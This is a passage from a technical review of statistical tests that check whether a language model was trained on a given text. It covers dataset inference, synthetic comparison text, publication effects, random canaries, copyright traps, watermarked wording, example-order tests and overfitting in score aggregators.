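All these controls compare one piece of text with another. Nik Khah's second design instead runs the same sentence through two models with different training data. It relies on the frequency of a sentence often differing between the two corpora. Across 747 mid-book sentences, the rank correlation between a sentence's copy counts in the two corpora was only 0.15.

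For each sentence, Nik Khah subtracted the loss under a Pythia model from the loss under an OLMo-2 model of similar size, and subtracted the logarithms of the copy counts in the same way. This cancels out the sentence's own difficulty, as long as that difficulty affects both models equally. If extra copies have a detectable effect, the loss difference should fall as the difference in log copy counts rises.

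One model family may also predict a particular author better for unrelated reasons, so Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same novel. The rank correlation between copies and the loss difference was −0.084 for the models of about 7 billion parameters (p = 0.016) and −0.065 for those of about 13 billion (p = 0.067), where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Copies therefore explain less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. Comparing whole novels gave −0.94 for the smaller pair, but from only six points. The correlation was weaker (−0.49) for the larger pair. Because memorisation normally grows with model size, Nik Khah suspects that the correlation between novels reflects how each model family handles each author's prose.

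On the smallest OLMo-2 model, a plain loss test had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, with overlapping intervals. For the famous lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies, the AUC was 0.83. Loss is a strong signal only for text with about a thousand copies or more. Text that common is famous in both corpora, so the design can't separate the effect of copies from the effect of fame. For less common text, copy counts vary independently of fame, but the loss signal is weak.

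This is less damaging to dataset inference than it may seem, because Nik Khah compared sentences with more and fewer copies, never a used book with an unused one, and found the faint trace by pooling hundreds of sentences, much as dataset inference does. The trace may also be stronger in larger models. On the famous lines, the gap between original and edit grew from 0.55 at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 13 billion, although every model was given the same 12 lines. Commercial models are much larger still. The more lasting lesson is that slightly unsuitable comparison text can easily swamp the signal an arbiter is looking for. In the range where most books fall, changing one word affected the loss far more than hundreds of extra copies did.

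### Synthetic text

An arbiter can also have another language model write as much comparison text as the test requires. Text written after the developer has finished training cannot have been in the training data.

Many membership scores wrongly rate machine-written text as training text. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) compared five scores on Wikipedia and arXiv text. With human-written non-members, the ten AUCs lay between 0.61 and 0.79. With non-members written by GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, five AUCs fell below 0.1, meaning those scores ranked nearly all the machine text as more like training text than the real training text. A few AUCs rose above 0.9, so the direction of the shift depends on the score. For perplexity, Zhao and colleagues explain that generated text is often simpler than human writing and therefore easier to predict.

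Synthetic comparison text would thus tend to hide real training when the test uses perplexity alone, but it leads to false positives when the test uses a freely fitted aggregator. When Zhao and colleagues ran the ordinary test with synthetic comparison text, the p-value was below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the suspect text.

Their own method, post-hoc dataset inference, tries to measure the difference between real and generated text and subtract it.

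1. **The suffix generator.** The arbiter cuts the author's published text into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and fine-tunes a generator on some of them. For each remaining snippet, the generator receives the first part and writes its own ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the comparison set.

2. **The text-only classifier.** A small neural network learns to tell real endings from generated ones by their text alone. It never queries the model under test.

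3. **The combined classifier.** A second classifier learns the same task from the text plus the target model's membership scores.

4. **The difference test.** Each classifier gives every ending a probability c of being generated. For each pair of endings the arbiter computes

D = [c_combined(generated) − c_combined(real)] − [c_text(generated) − c_text(real)]

and a one-sided t-test checks whether D is above zero on average. Suppose the text-only classifier gives the generated endings an average of 0.53 and the real ones 0.47, a gap of 0.06, and the combined classifier gives them 0.55 and 0.45, a gap of 0.10. The method then attributes the extra 0.04 to training.

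The generator's quality matters a great deal. When GPT-4 paraphrased the suspect text, a small classifier identified the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly because words like "remarkable" and "moreover" were too common in them. For endings from the fine-tuned generator, the AUC was 0.52. Zhao and colleagues also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive, so that low perplexity can count only towards "real". This prevents the reversal that causes the ordinary aggregator to wrongly flag innocent developers.

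They tested the method on 16 parts of the Pile with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Every p-value was 0.04 or less for text the model had trained on, and between 0.06 and 1.00 for unused text. The lowest p-values for unused text were 0.06 for Stack Exchange, 0.07 for GitHub, 0.07 for EuroParl (proceedings of the European Parliament) and 0.09 for FreeLaw (US court opinions). Zhao and colleagues write that all the unused sets were above 0.1, which is wrong for these four.

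At their threshold of 0.05, the method produced no false positives. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues use, it would have produced four in 16. A test with a true false-positive rate of 10% would produce 1.6 on average, and four or more about 7% of the time, so this result is a warning sign but not proof that the rate is too high. In two larger Pythia models, unused FreeLaw text had a p-value of 0.05, right at the stricter threshold.

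The combined classifier can also beat the text-only one when the model never trained on the suspect text, which the method assumes cannot happen. A large model's loss can help distinguish human from machine writing even when both are new to it, and a small classifier that learns from 2,000 endings will miss some of that information. The AUCs that Zhao and colleagues report suggest this happens. Adding the target model's scores raised the AUC by 2.5 points on unused FreeLaw text, but by only 0.8 points on Wikipedia text the model had trained on. A later retest, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), also found that the mismatch between real and generated text was the dominant factor on small sets. One safeguard would be to run the whole procedure on known unused corpora, with a fresh generator each time, and rank the suspect corpus's result among theirs.

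### When publication itself changes the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that the test could still fail even if an arbiter had comparison text that matched the suspect corpus in every way, because publishing a book changes what other people write.

In one hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, so "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was as likely to be published as the Harry Potter version. The Leo Osborne version is then an ideal draft, equal in quality and different only by chance. Suppose a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data, perhaps keeping only freely licensed text such as Wikipedia. The model will still predict the Harry Potter version better, because so much of the remaining text discusses Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

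The proof that ranking works assumes that the model is independent of which version the author published, which is false here. To find the correct null distribution, someone would have to replace every mention of Harry Potter on the web with Leo Osborne, work out how the culture would have developed around that character instead, and retrain the model.

A calibration set of recent books doesn't help either. The 99 calibration novelists in the earlier example published after the developer had stopped collecting data, so the model can't have trained on reviews of their books, but it may have trained on years of reviews of the suspect's novel. Ranking doesn't correct for this difference, because it cancels only flaws that affect all the authors equally.

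The effect is presumably larger for more famous works. A novel with four reviews and no Wikipedia article can have had little influence on anyone's training data. The effect is also likely to be strongest for invented names, places and much-quoted lines. The arbiter could leave out passages that contain them, but would then have less text to test. Min-K% may be especially vulnerable because it uses only the least predictable tokens in a passage, and invented names will often be among them.

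A common response to distribution shift is to choose known non-members that match the suspect corpus, as Shi and colleagues did for OLMo-Detect. But books with similar text can still differ in how they were received. To remove the publication effect by matching, the arbiter would need books that came out before the cutoff, attracted similar attention, and never entered the training data. Usually only the developer's records could identify them.

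*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for such corrections by analogy with medicine. Inclusion in the training data is the treatment, and the membership score is the outcome. An audit of a finished model is an observational study, so a fair comparison requires unconfoundedness and overlap, among other conditions. Unconfoundedness means that inclusion is as good as random among texts with the same measured features. Overlap means that texts with any given features could have been included or excluded. If date is one of the features, text from after the cutoff fails the overlap condition because it had no chance of inclusion. Leaving date out makes unconfoundedness doubtful instead. The publication effect also makes unconfoundedness doubtful unless the arbiter measures fame.

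**Sensitivity bounds.** If the arbiter can't remove a bias, it can calculate how large the bias would have to be to overturn the result. In the earlier example with 1,000 passages in each set, the gap was 0.1 standard deviations, its standard error was 0.045 and the p-value was 0.013. A bias of only 0.027 standard deviations would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. With 10,000 passages in each set and the same gap, the bias would have to be 0.077. A bias of 0.1 would explain the whole gap, however many passages were tested. This calculation is worth reporting, but it can't settle whether a corpus was used unless independent evidence limits how large the bias could be. Trials on unused corpora can provide that limit for differences in editing or style. They can provide it for the publication effect only if the unused books were as well known as the suspect ones when the developer collected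 its data.

An author can avoid this problem by adding a randomly chosen string that nobody will read or repeat to a text before publishing it. The strings that were not chosen are a fair comparison because only chance separates them from the one that was, and publication does not lead people to copy the string elsewhere. This method cannot be used for books already in print.

### Checking for a shift

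A simple check is to train a classifier to tell suspect text from comparison text without querying the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that such classifiers could reliably separate the supposed training text from the supposed non-training text in existing evaluations. An arbiter can train one on half the documents in each set and test it on the rest. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the two sets differ in ways unrelated to training, and those differences alone may explain a gap in membership scores.

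An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the two sets may still differ in ways the classifier missed. A bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at word frequencies, averaged an AUC of 0.50 on the matched sets of Shi and colleagues. It also scored 0.50 on one kind of synthetic text that Zhao and colleagues tried, but a small neural classifier reached 0.59 on the same text. In the blog experiment, dataset inference gave a false positive with a p-value of 0.002 in a case where the neural classifier scored 0.52.

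When the model is fixed and hasn't trained on either set, a passage's membership score depends only on its text, so a perfect text classifier would separate the sets at least as well as any membership score. Real classifiers are far from perfect, and the shifts that matter are tiny. A bias of 0.027 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.508, but with 1,000 passages in each set, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.013. A classifier check will therefore catch a large shift, but it can't show that a small one is absent. It also can't detect publication effects, since these come from the model's other training data.

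A negative-control model, which its developer finished before the suspect corpus existed, can test more of the procedure. The arbiter repeats the full test on this model, with the same text and a freshly fitted aggregator. If the test flags a 2024 novel on a model from 2022, something other than training on the novel must be responsible. This check should reveal clumsy drafts, ill-fitting edits and recognisably synthetic endings. It won't reveal publication effects, because the older model predates the reviews as well as the book. It may also miss a difference in date, because the novel and the newer comparison text both postdate the older model's training.

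For those two problems, a better control is a recent open model whose published training data contain reviews of the novel but not the novel itself. An index such as infini-gram can confirm that exact sentences are missing from the data, but it can't rule out every reformatted copy. Nik Khah's two-model design is similar, and its comparison of whole novels suggests that two model families can differ in how well they predict an author for reasons unrelated to copies in the training data. The arbiter should therefore measure the difference between target and control for many unused books before interpreting the difference for a single book. One clean run on a control model is also weak evidence that a test is reliable, because a test that wrongly flags 30% of unused corpora will still pass 70% of the time.

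### What a departure from exchangeability costs

The δ bound of Niu and colleagues limits the damage that a shift can do. If the real distribution of the results differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ in the probability of any event, then with n calibration results and a threshold of α,

false positive rate ≤ ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) + δ.

Flagging the suspect is an event, so its real probability differs from its probability under the exchangeable distribution by at most δ. The latter probability is at most the first term, which proves the bound. The same δ is added to their bounds for the energy test and the false discovery rate.

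Strict thresholds suffer most, because δ doesn't shrink along with the threshold. With 999 calibration corpora, the bounds are as follows.

| δ | Bound at a threshold of 0.05 | Bound at a threshold of 0.001 | Most false accusations to expect among 500 unused corpora at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 5.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 20.5 |

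A departure δ of 0.01 hardly matters at a threshold of 0.05, but at a threshold of 0.001 it allows a false positive rate eleven times the nominal one. To stay within twice the nominal rate at that stricter threshold, the arbiter needs a δ of at most 0.001.

The bound covers the worst case, and many differences between the calibration corpora and the unused suspects raise the false positive rate by less. Suppose that corpus results follow a bell curve and that unused suspects score higher than calibration corpora by a tenth of the standard deviation between corpora. Then δ is about 0.04 and the bound at a threshold of 0.001 is 0.041, but with a very large calibration set the actual false positive rate is only about 0.0014. A shift of a whole standard deviation would raise the actual rate to 0.018.

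Differences that affect only a few corpora can raise the false positive rate much more for their size. If one in a hundred unused suspect corpora is so famous that it outscores every calibration corpus, δ is at most 0.01, but the actual false positive rate at a threshold of 0.001 is about 0.011, almost exactly the bound. Publication effects could plausibly produce this pattern.

Even an imbalance in answer length within the calibration set can push the false discovery rate above its target. Niu and colleagues varied this length in an audit of medical questions and answers. The false discovery rate exceeded its 10% target when long answers dominated the calibration set and only a tenth of the audited records were training data.

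The arbiter can't calculate δ from a single suspect's results. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is at most 0.001 would take about 3,000 independent null trials without a single flag. The trials would also have to include well-known books in the same proportion as the suspects, and unused books that were well known before the cutoff are the hardest to find.

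## Tests whose null distribution is fixed by randomisation

An owner who hasn't yet published a text can test for its use without a calibration set. The owner draws a mark at random from a large set of alternatives and adds it to the text before publishing. If the developer doesn't train on the text, the model doesn't depend on the draw, so the mark should score better than all the alternatives only by chance. The larger the set, the less likely this is. Unmarked text has no such guarantee, because nobody drew it at random from a known set.

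### The rank lemma

Zhang and colleagues prove the basic result for a canary, a meaningless string that an owner plants in a text in order to detect training on it. Let X be the set of possible canaries and |X| its size. The owner draws one member of X, each with equal probability, and publishes it with the text. Later, an arbiter computes the model's loss on every member of X and sorts them from lowest to highest. The test flags the text if the owner's canary is among the first k. If the model is independent of the draw, then

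probability of a false positive ≤ k/|X|.

The proof starts with a fixed model. Its losses rank the members of X, and at most k of them can be in the first k places. The owner was equally likely to draw any member, so the chance that it drew one of those k is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every model the training run could have produced, so it also holds on average over training runs.

The proof holds even if some strings are much easier for the model to predict than others. The owner creates exchangeability by drawing at random, whereas an arbiter using calibration corpora has to assume it. The false positive rate is calculated over repeated draws, with the text and the model held fixed, so it applies to each author separately, and a writer of formulaic romances is no more likely than anyone else to make a false accusation.

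Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier, one of a billion possible, to each article. Suppose an article carries 456-844-200, and only six other identifiers have a lower loss. Its rank is 7, so the p-value is 7 in a billion. Computing a billion losses takes a lot of compute, so the arbiter can draw 999,999 other identifiers at random. If two of them have a loss at least as low as the real identifier's, the p-value is 3 in a million.

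The identifier must be drawn at random, because a model trained on other articles could predict a running number or one that encodes the date. The draw must also not affect what other people write, so Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a canary in the page's code, where only a crawler is likely to read it.

### Random strings and copyright traps

A string that occurs once in one article will probably leave no detectable trace, so the owner needs to repeat it. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) append the same random string to every document in a collection. The test statistic is the model's average loss on that string, and its average losses on fresh strings from the same generator form the null distribution. In their experiments with small models, marking more than about 200 documents improved detection little. Longer strings were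 easier to detect, because averaging over more tokens reduces the variation in loss among the fresh strings.

Wei and colleagues also tried this on a large model, BLOOM, which is open and has 176 billion parameters. They tested it on hashes, nearly random strings that software computes from files, some of which happened to recur in BLOOM's training data. Detection was reliable above about 90 occurrences. One 128-character hash with only 12 occurrences was ten standard deviations from the alternatives, but two others that recurred many times within a single document gave weak results.

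"Reliable" here means a gap of two standard deviations, or a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 if the losses are normally distributed. A p-value of 10⁻⁶ requires a gap of 4.75 standard deviations, so a screen of many corpora may need many more copies or longer strings.

Smaller models can need far more repetition. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted trap sentences into books and had a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these books and other text for 3 trillion tokens in total. Each book had its own trap, and the model saw each book twice. The AUCs for the most effective score were as follows.

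| Length of trap | 100 copies in the book | 1,000 copies in the book |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.64 | 0.75 |

A thousand copies of a 100-token trap total 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment, which is feasible only in hidden web text. Even with that many copies, an AUC of 0.75 gives a power of about 24% at a threshold of 0.05 if the scores follow a bell curve. By the same calculation, a publisher who averaged the scores over about 35 books with separate traps would have 80% power at a threshold of 10⁻⁶. Less predictable traps also work better, with AUCs of about 0.8 for the 100-token traps that were hardest to predict.

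Meeus and colleagues report AUCs rather than p-values. But an owner who keeps the program that generated the trap can produce as many alternative traps as needed and apply the rank lemma to get a p-value.

### Wording chosen by a secret key

An owner can also hide the mark in the wording of the text. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) tested the following procedure.

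1. The owner draws a secret key. For every possible pair of preceding tokens, the key splits the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. A language model paraphrases the owner's documents with a bias towards green tokens, and the owner publishes the paraphrases.
3. The arbiter runs the suspect model over the published text and records the token it rates most likely at each position. The statistic is the number of green tokens among these predictions. Each two-token context counts only once, since the model could otherwise pick up green tokens from earlier in the passage.
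4. The arbiter recounts the same predictions under 999,999 other random keys. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by a million.

A standard formula could replace step 4, since about half the predictions should be green by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid it because their early experiments suggested that the key, the text and the model can interact in ways that invalidate its p-values.

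Ranking among keys doesn't remove this problem entirely. Over many keys, the p-values for models that had not trained on marked text were close to uniform, as they should be, but one key scored consistently higher than another on these models. The lemma allows for a few unlucky draws like this. The test also departs slightly from the lemma, because the arbiter rescores one published text under each key instead of paraphrasing it again for each key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners try out keys on other models and choose one that scores low. If the arbiter still ranks it among unselected keys, the selection should favour the developer.

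The mark needed several passes to become detectable. In training runs of about 10 billion tokens, a single pass over roughly half a million marked tokens gave results no different from unmarked text. When the model was trained from scratch, eight passes produced a clear gap and sixteen lowered p-values to the minimum of 10⁻⁶. The signal was weaker in a model that had already been pretrained. In the same experiments, comparisons of loss separated used from unused text almost perfectly, even after one pass, but they relied on closely matched comparison data that an outside auditor seldom has.

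**Published and private versions.** In *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), the owner of a set of documents makes several rephrasings of each one, each marked with its own key, then publishes one and keeps the others private. The arbiter compares the model's perplexity on the published version with its average perplexity on the private ones, using a paired t-test over all the documents. Rastogi and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four marked benchmarks once each. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 to 0.000007.

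The rank lemma doesn't support p-values this small. If the owner chooses one of six versions for a whole benchmark, ranking that version among the six can't give a p-value below 1/6. The t-test gives smaller p-values because it treats each document as separate evidence, but the same key determined the wording of every document, and that wording may be easier for the model to predict.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) measured the effect with 1,000 random sets of keys on models that had never trained on the marked text. The t-test's false positive rate reached 15.8%, against a nominal rate of 5%. Clipping the most extreme differences, as Rastogi and colleagues recommend, further biased the test towards concluding that a model had trained on the text. Rastogi and colleagues had found no false positives in 12 checks on a Pythia model,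 but a test with a false positive rate of 15.8% would produce none in 12 independent checks about 13% of the time.

An owner could fix this by choosing the published version separately for each document. With six versions of each of 1,000 documents, there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections, and the arbiter can rank the real one among a million random ones. The arbiter needs no further queries once it has the perplexity of all 6,000 texts.

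**Word pairs.** Huang and colleagues propose a test that needs only a chatbot's replies, not its token probabilities. The owner lists moderately common words in the dataset, draws 250 pairs of them at random, and has a language model edit the dataset slightly so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The arbiter has the suspect model write 20,000 short texts. For every possible pair of listed words, the arbiter measures how much more strongly the two words are associated in these texts than in the original dataset. The statistic is the number of the owner's 250 secret pairs for which this increase exceeds a fixed cut-off.

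If 2% of all pairs exceed the cut-off, about 5 of the 250 secret pairs should do so by chance. Finding 15 would give a p-value of about 0.0002, calculated as for drawing balls from an urn without replacement. The calculation holds even if the model's replies resemble each other, because the only randomness it uses is the owner's draw of the secret pairs.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models for three passes on sets of 1,000 marked exam questions. The test detected the mark at the 0.05 level in 58 of 60 runs. When they diluted one set to 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens, the median p-value was below 0.05 for only two of the four models. On models without the mark, the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the nominal rate over 1,000 random keys. They did not test the method on pre-training, where a book would be a far smaller share of the data.

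A mark fixes the null distribution only if it is chosen at random. German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) replace the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms in *LexiMark*. They report that six marked records were enough for a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. But because a rule chose the words, the arbiter has no equally likely alternatives to rank the mark against, and still needs suitable records known not to have been used in training.

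### The order of examples

The order of the entries in a dataset can also serve as a random mark if the owner shuffles them before publication. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) compute the log-probability that a model assigns to the whole dataset in its published order and in many random shuffles. The shuffles replace the calibration corpora in the rank p-value.

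Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most of about 1,000 examples, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. A permutation test with 100 shuffles detected every set that appeared at least ten times. Some sets were detectable after only two appearances.

Each shuffle requires another pass through the whole dataset, so reaching a very small p-value takes a lot of computation. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the dataset into 50 pieces, compare the published order with the average shuffle within each piece, and run a t-test on the results. This gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for one set, which would have taken about a hundred billion shuffles to match. But the t-test's guarantee on false positives is only approximate, unlike the exact guarantee from ranking the published order among the shuffles.

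This test suits quizzes and collections of short entries, but not novels, because any competent model will predict a novel's chapters better in their proper order. It also requires the model to have processed many entries together during training, so it won't work for a newspaper whose articles are on separate web pages.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models across many languages, applied the order test to public models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all but one at a threshold of 0.001. The auditors had not shuffled these existing datasets before publication, so the threshold is the false positive rate only if the publishers' original order was random. If a publisher had grouped similar questions together, a model might assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having trained on it.

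### Verbatim extraction

A plaintiff can also try to make the model reproduce a passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a related ranking test. Let P be the set of prompts the plaintiff tries and U the set of plausible continuations. If all the continuations are equally likely beforehand and the developer did not train on the passage, the false positive rate is roughly at most |P|/|U|, because each prompt produces one output and the prompts can therefore produce at most |P| of the |U| continuations.

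Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, with two plausible choices for each. Then |U| is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and a thousand prompts give a bound of about 10⁻¹². If the average number of choices per token is only 1.1, |U| is about 117 and the bound is useless. Nobody drew the passage from a list of known length, so the plaintiff has to argue that |U| is large. That argument is weak for stock phrases, for sequences such as "5 6 7 8", and for any passage that can be guessed from the prompt.

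Extraction works for books already in print, which is a major advantage over planted marks. But most passages can't be extracted, and a famous passage may have reached the model through quotations on websites rather than from the book itself.

### Screening hundreds of corpora

A screen of 500 corpora might use a p-value threshold of 0.0001 for each, based on a Bonferroni correction for a 5% chance of any false accusation. To reach that threshold by ranking against calibration corpora, the arbiter would need 9,999 unused archives. With random marks, a computer can generate 9,999 alternatives almost instantly, and a million alternatives allow p-values as low as 10⁻⁶. More alternatives lower the smallest possible p-value, but they don't make a faint mark easier to detect.

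The amount of computation needed for a million alternatives depends on the test. For a 100-token canary, the arbiter must run 100 million tokens through the model. For a test based on the ordering of 1,000 entries of 100 tokens each, the arbiter must run 100 billion. For the green-token test, the arbiter runs the model once and recounts its predictions under each key.

Random marks also avoid the risk that one unrepresentative calibration set distorts every p-value at once. If owners draw their marks independently and the arbiter draws fresh alternatives for each mark, the p-values of the unused corpora are independent.

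However, marks from many owners can interfere with each other. Wei and colleagues also tested marks that replace letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. Unlike random strings, these marks became weaker as more owners used the method, because most variants of a common word then appeared somewhere in the training data.

### Limits of random marks

A developer's data cleaning can remove a mark. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that their traps would not survive deduplication of repeated sequences, though most developers deduplicate whole documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to survive this, but notes that a developer who looks for traps could still remove them. Marks in the wording are harder to find, and the word-pair mark usually survived random deletion of a fifth of the words, but a thorough rewrite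 can erase any of them. Removal lowers the test's power without raising its false positive rate, so a negative result is inconclusive.

A positive result shows that the mark reached the model, but not how. If a pirate site copied a marked article, the developer may have trained on that copy without visiting the publisher's site. If another site quoted only a few marked paragraphs, the developer may have trained on those paragraphs without using the rest of the archive.

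The owner also has to prove that they drew the canary before seeing the model. Someone who chose one afterwards could search a million strings for the one with the lowest loss and claim a p-value of 10⁻⁶. To rule this out, the owner can deposit the key and the list of alternatives with a third party before publication.

Random marks can't be used to test for training on copies of books and articles that were published without them. Marking a new edition makes it possible to test for training on that edition, but not on earlier ones.

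## Overfitting and hidden choices in score aggregators

For books already in print without a random mark, the arbiter has to rely on ordinary membership scores. Dataset inference uses a fitted aggregator to combine these scores. Fitting the aggregator can cause false positives even when the suspect and comparison passages come from the same source and there is no distribution shift.

### Separating two halves of the same corpus

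Suppose an arbiter takes 500 passages from one unused corpus, labels a random 250 of them "suspect" and the rest "comparison", and computes 52 membership scores for each. The labels are meaningless, but a least-squares regression will still find weights that partly predict them. With k scores and n passages it explains, on average, a share k/(n − 1) of the variance in the labels by chance, which here is 52/499, or 10.4%. If the arbiter then runs the t-test on the same 500 passages, the statistic is about

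t ≈ √[ k(n − 2) / (n − 1 − k) ]

or 7.6, and the p-value is less than one in a trillion. The regression seems to separate the two halves with an AUC of 0.69, well above the 0.56 that perplexity averaged on real pre-training text in OLMo-Detect.

Adding passages barely helps, because the formula approaches √k as n grows, and √52 is 7.2. Using fewer scores helps much more. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* describes a retest of dataset inference with four scores and 250 fitting passages on each side, for which the formula gives 2.0. The 52 scores that Maini and colleagues use overlap heavily, which should also reduce the problem. If they behave like 20 independent scores, the statistic is about 4.6 and the p-value about 3 in a million, so the test would still wrongly conclude with high confidence that the corpus was used in training.

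Dataset inference avoids this by running the t-test on the B halves. If the B passages are independent of the A passages, the fixed weights do not systematically favour either set, and the t-test keeps its nominal false positive rate however badly the regression overfitted.

An arbiter can check both claims on any unused corpus.

1. Draw 1,000 passages, each from a different document, and compute their scores once.
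2. Label half of them "suspect" at random, split each set into A and B halves, and fit the regression on the A halves.
3. Run the t-test on the A halves, then on the B halves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times with new random labels, and count how often each p-value is below 0.05.

The A halves should give a false positive nearly every time, and the B halves about 5% of the time.

### Leakage between the halves

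The simulation draws each passage from a different document, but an author's passages come from a few books. Suppose the arbiter compares ten unused books with ten other unused books by the same author. Each book has its own typical value on each score, so the two groups of books differ slightly by chance. If the arbiter splits the text by passage, every book contributes to both the A and the B halves. The chance difference that the regression finds in A is then also present in B, where the t-test detects it.

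The size of this effect depends on the number of independent scores k, the number of passages m from each book in each half, and the correlation ρ between passages from the same book. The statistic on the held-out passages averages about

t ≈ √k × mρ / √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

instead of zero. With 52 independent scores, 100 passages per book in each half and a correlation of only 0.01, this is 5.1, so the test would wrongly flag the author's books more than 99% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. With ten independent scores it would be 2.2, and the test would flag them about two thirds of the time. A single fixed score on the same passages would give a false positive rate of 12%, because clustering makes the standard error too small but there are no weights to overfit. The number of books cancels out of the formula, so adding more books doesn't help.

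Zhao and colleagues' false positive on one blogger's posts fits this formula, because their p-value fell as they took more passages from each post.

The remedy is to keep each book entirely within one half. With five books from each group in each half, weights fitted to the A books carry no information about the chance differences between the B books, and the average statistic returns to zero. The false positive rate is still about 17% if the t-test treats the 200 passages from each B book as independent, so the arbiter should also average the scores within each book before running the test.

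Near-duplicates cause the same leak on a smaller scale. A short story may appear in two collections, and a newspaper may print the same background paragraph in dozens of articles. The arbiter should keep all copies in the same half. If the corpus and the comparison text have different authors, though, splitting can't remove the difference in style. That difference is real and will also appear in any held-out passages, so it is a distribution shift and not overfitting.

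### The preprocessing choices of the 2024 pipeline

Maini and colleagues make several choices between computing the scores and reporting a p-value, and each can change the result.

Many of the 52 scores differ only in whether they use perplexity or log-likelihood, or a ratio or a difference. The rest include comparisons with four reference models, with compressed file size, and with copies of the passage containing typos, synonyms, deletions or changed capitals. In the fitted regressions, perplexity's weight ranged from 0.63 on Ubuntu chat logs to −0.45 on YouTube subtitles. A positive weight links high perplexity to the comparison set, as training on the suspect text should. Weights on overlapping scores can change sign without much meaning, but this range shows that the aggregator isn't limited to differences that training would cause. When Zhao and colleagues removed the requirement for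 positive weights from their own method, the p-value for unused text fell from 1.0 to 0.43, and the p-value for training text rose from below 0.001 to 0.004.

**Outliers and normalisation.** The pipeline puts all the scores on a common scale and then replaces the highest and lowest 2.5% of values of each score with that score's mean. If the arbiter calculates this mean for each set separately before splitting, both suspect halves contain a value that depends on all the suspect passages, and likewise for the comparison set. This is another leak between the halves, and with 52 independent scores it would raise a nominal false positive rate of 5% to about 10%. Taking the means and scales from the A halves alone, with both sets pooled, avoids the problem.

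Maini and colleagues also describe the outlier step in two ways. When they explain the procedure, they say they replace outliers with the mean. When they compare preprocessing methods, they say they chose to remove outliers, and they list "mean correction" among the less reliable alternatives. Anyone repeating the test would have to check the code to see which method they used.

After the regression gives each B passage a single number, the arbiter trims a second time, discarding the highest and lowest 2.5% of these numbers, and runs the t-test on the rest. Trimming reduces the spread of the remaining values more than it reduces the uncertainty of their average. If the arbiter trims each set separately and the numbers follow a bell curve, an ordinary t-test therefore underestimates the standard error by about 11%. This raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 7%, or from 10% to about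 13%. Applying the same two cut-offs to both sets avoids this.

Maini and colleagues compared six preprocessing variants on unused text from all 20 parts of the Pile. At their p-value threshold of 0.1, three of the six gave at least one false positive. The p-values for the two parts where these occurred were as follows:

| Preprocessing | Books3 | USPTO (patents) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction and removal | 0.05 | 0.05 |
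| Correction and removal, normalised | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Correction only | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Correction only, normalised | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Removal only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Removal only, normalised (the chosen variant) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The passages and the model were the same in every row, so the preprocessing alone turned a clear negative into a false positive. Maini and colleagues sensibly give these false positives as a reason for rejecting the other variants. But this means they chose the final variant partly because it produced no false positives on these 20 datasets, so that result is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh data.

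The choice of threshold can also be hidden. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* retested post-hoc dataset inference with a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.05, partly because p-values for training text were high, according to a footnote. The change did not affect the results on the Pile, where no p-value lay between 0.05 and 0.1, but an arbiter who made the same change after seeing the data in a real dispute would double the nominal false positive rate.

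### Combining p-values from ten random splits

The split into A and B halves is random, so another seed gives another p-value. *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) calls the use of a single split a "p-value lottery". An accuser could try several seeds and report only the lowest p-value. Two random halves of the same passages share about half their members, so their test statistics have a correlation of about 0.5. If the statistics follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten p-values for an unused corpus falls below 0.05 about 25% of the time.

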